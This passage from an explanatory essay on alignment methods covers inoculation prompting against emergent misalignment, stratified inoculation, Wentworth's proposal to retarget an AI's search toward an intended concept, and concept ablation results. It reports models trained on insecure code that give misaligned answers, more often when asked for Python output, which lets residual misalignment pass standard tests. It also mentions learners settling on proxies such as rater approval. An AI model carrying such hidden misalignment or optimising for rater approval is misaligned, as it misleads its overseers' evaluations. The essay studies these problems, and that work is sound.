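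Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in a simpler remedy, training on good examples after the bad ones. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions about 0.04% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.4%. That is still low, but it means a model can pass the standard tests for emergent misalignment and still have some of it.

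Newer versions of inoculation are meant to narrow the trigger. Stratified inoculation, from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), applies the instruction to only part of the training data and uses other prompts, including ones that negate the instruction, for the rest. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares several methods on a task called "sports". With one model, ordinary inoculation cut leakage of the unwanted trait from 0.89 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, but also cut retention of the wanted trait from 90% to 19%. Stratified inoculation cut leakage to 0.14, with retention at 96%. The gains were smaller on one of the other two models, so it is unclear how general they are.

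### Making the concept the goal

Wentworth proposes a more direct method, "retargeting the search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Engineers would find the AI's own concept of what they want it to aim for, such as human values or what the user intends, and the part of the AI that searches for ways to reach a goal. They would then connect the search to that concept. This would be like changing the destination in a satnav, which can use the same map and method to plan a route anywhere.

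The proposal makes two large assumptions. The first is that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, so that the AI has a usable concept of the target. The second is that training produces a general search process that can take a new goal.

Critics doubt the second assumption in particular, because efficient search usually depends on shortcuts that suit one goal. A chess program searches quickly because it has learned which positions tend to lead to a win, and that knowledge would be of little use if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible. Much of a mind's purpose may likewise lie in which plans it thinks of, so changing how it chooses among ten plans won't help if all ten serve the old goal. One critic expected that we couldn't retarget an adult human even if we could read and edit the brain. A person's values may be spread across habits, emotions and trained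 perceptions, with no single place where someone could put in a different goal.

Wentworth replies that a capable system would work out new shortcuts for each new problem or reuse general ones. That is plausible for a system that has to solve many unfamiliar problems, but such a system could still rely on habits for most of what it does.

Nadaf's experiments give the critics some support. Removing the reckless-character directions during training prevented general misalignment completely, but removing them from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about 36% of it. Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the trained weights also failed, though all three located it in a similar way. Even a fairly simple trait was therefore hard to remove by changing one place in the model after training.

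The first assumption has problems too. The essay *the pointer resolution problem* argues that an AI's concepts might correspond to what we care about but be very fuzzy. This fuzziness matters more here than in the other methods because a powerful search would exploit the concept's errors, as the search for the highest-scoring face does.

### Which methods need a natural category

The methods differ in what the network must already contain:

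| Method | What the network needs to have already | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about ambiguous cases | The intended rule, among those it considers | Correct answers |
| Conservative concepts | A short list of sensible rules | Typical examples |
| Similarity judgements | Most of the relevant information, even if badly weighted | Many human judgements |
| Concept ablation and blocking | The *unwanted* concept, separate from the wanted one | A way to find the unwanted concept |
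| Inoculation prompting | An understanding of the *unwanted* behaviour | A good description of that behaviour |
| Retargeting the search | The intended concept and a general search process | A way to find and connect them |

Only retargeting needs a clean version of the intended concept that engineers can pick out. Blocking and inoculation depend more on the unwanted category being natural. They work against "villain" because a model has a fairly compact idea of a villain, which engineers can find inside it or describe in a sentence. They would be harder to use against "what the raters will approve", because that category and "good" cover nearly the same cases in most of what a model does. Neither method supplies the intended category, because once the easiest rule is removed, the learner takes the next easiest one that fits, which may not be the one we meant.
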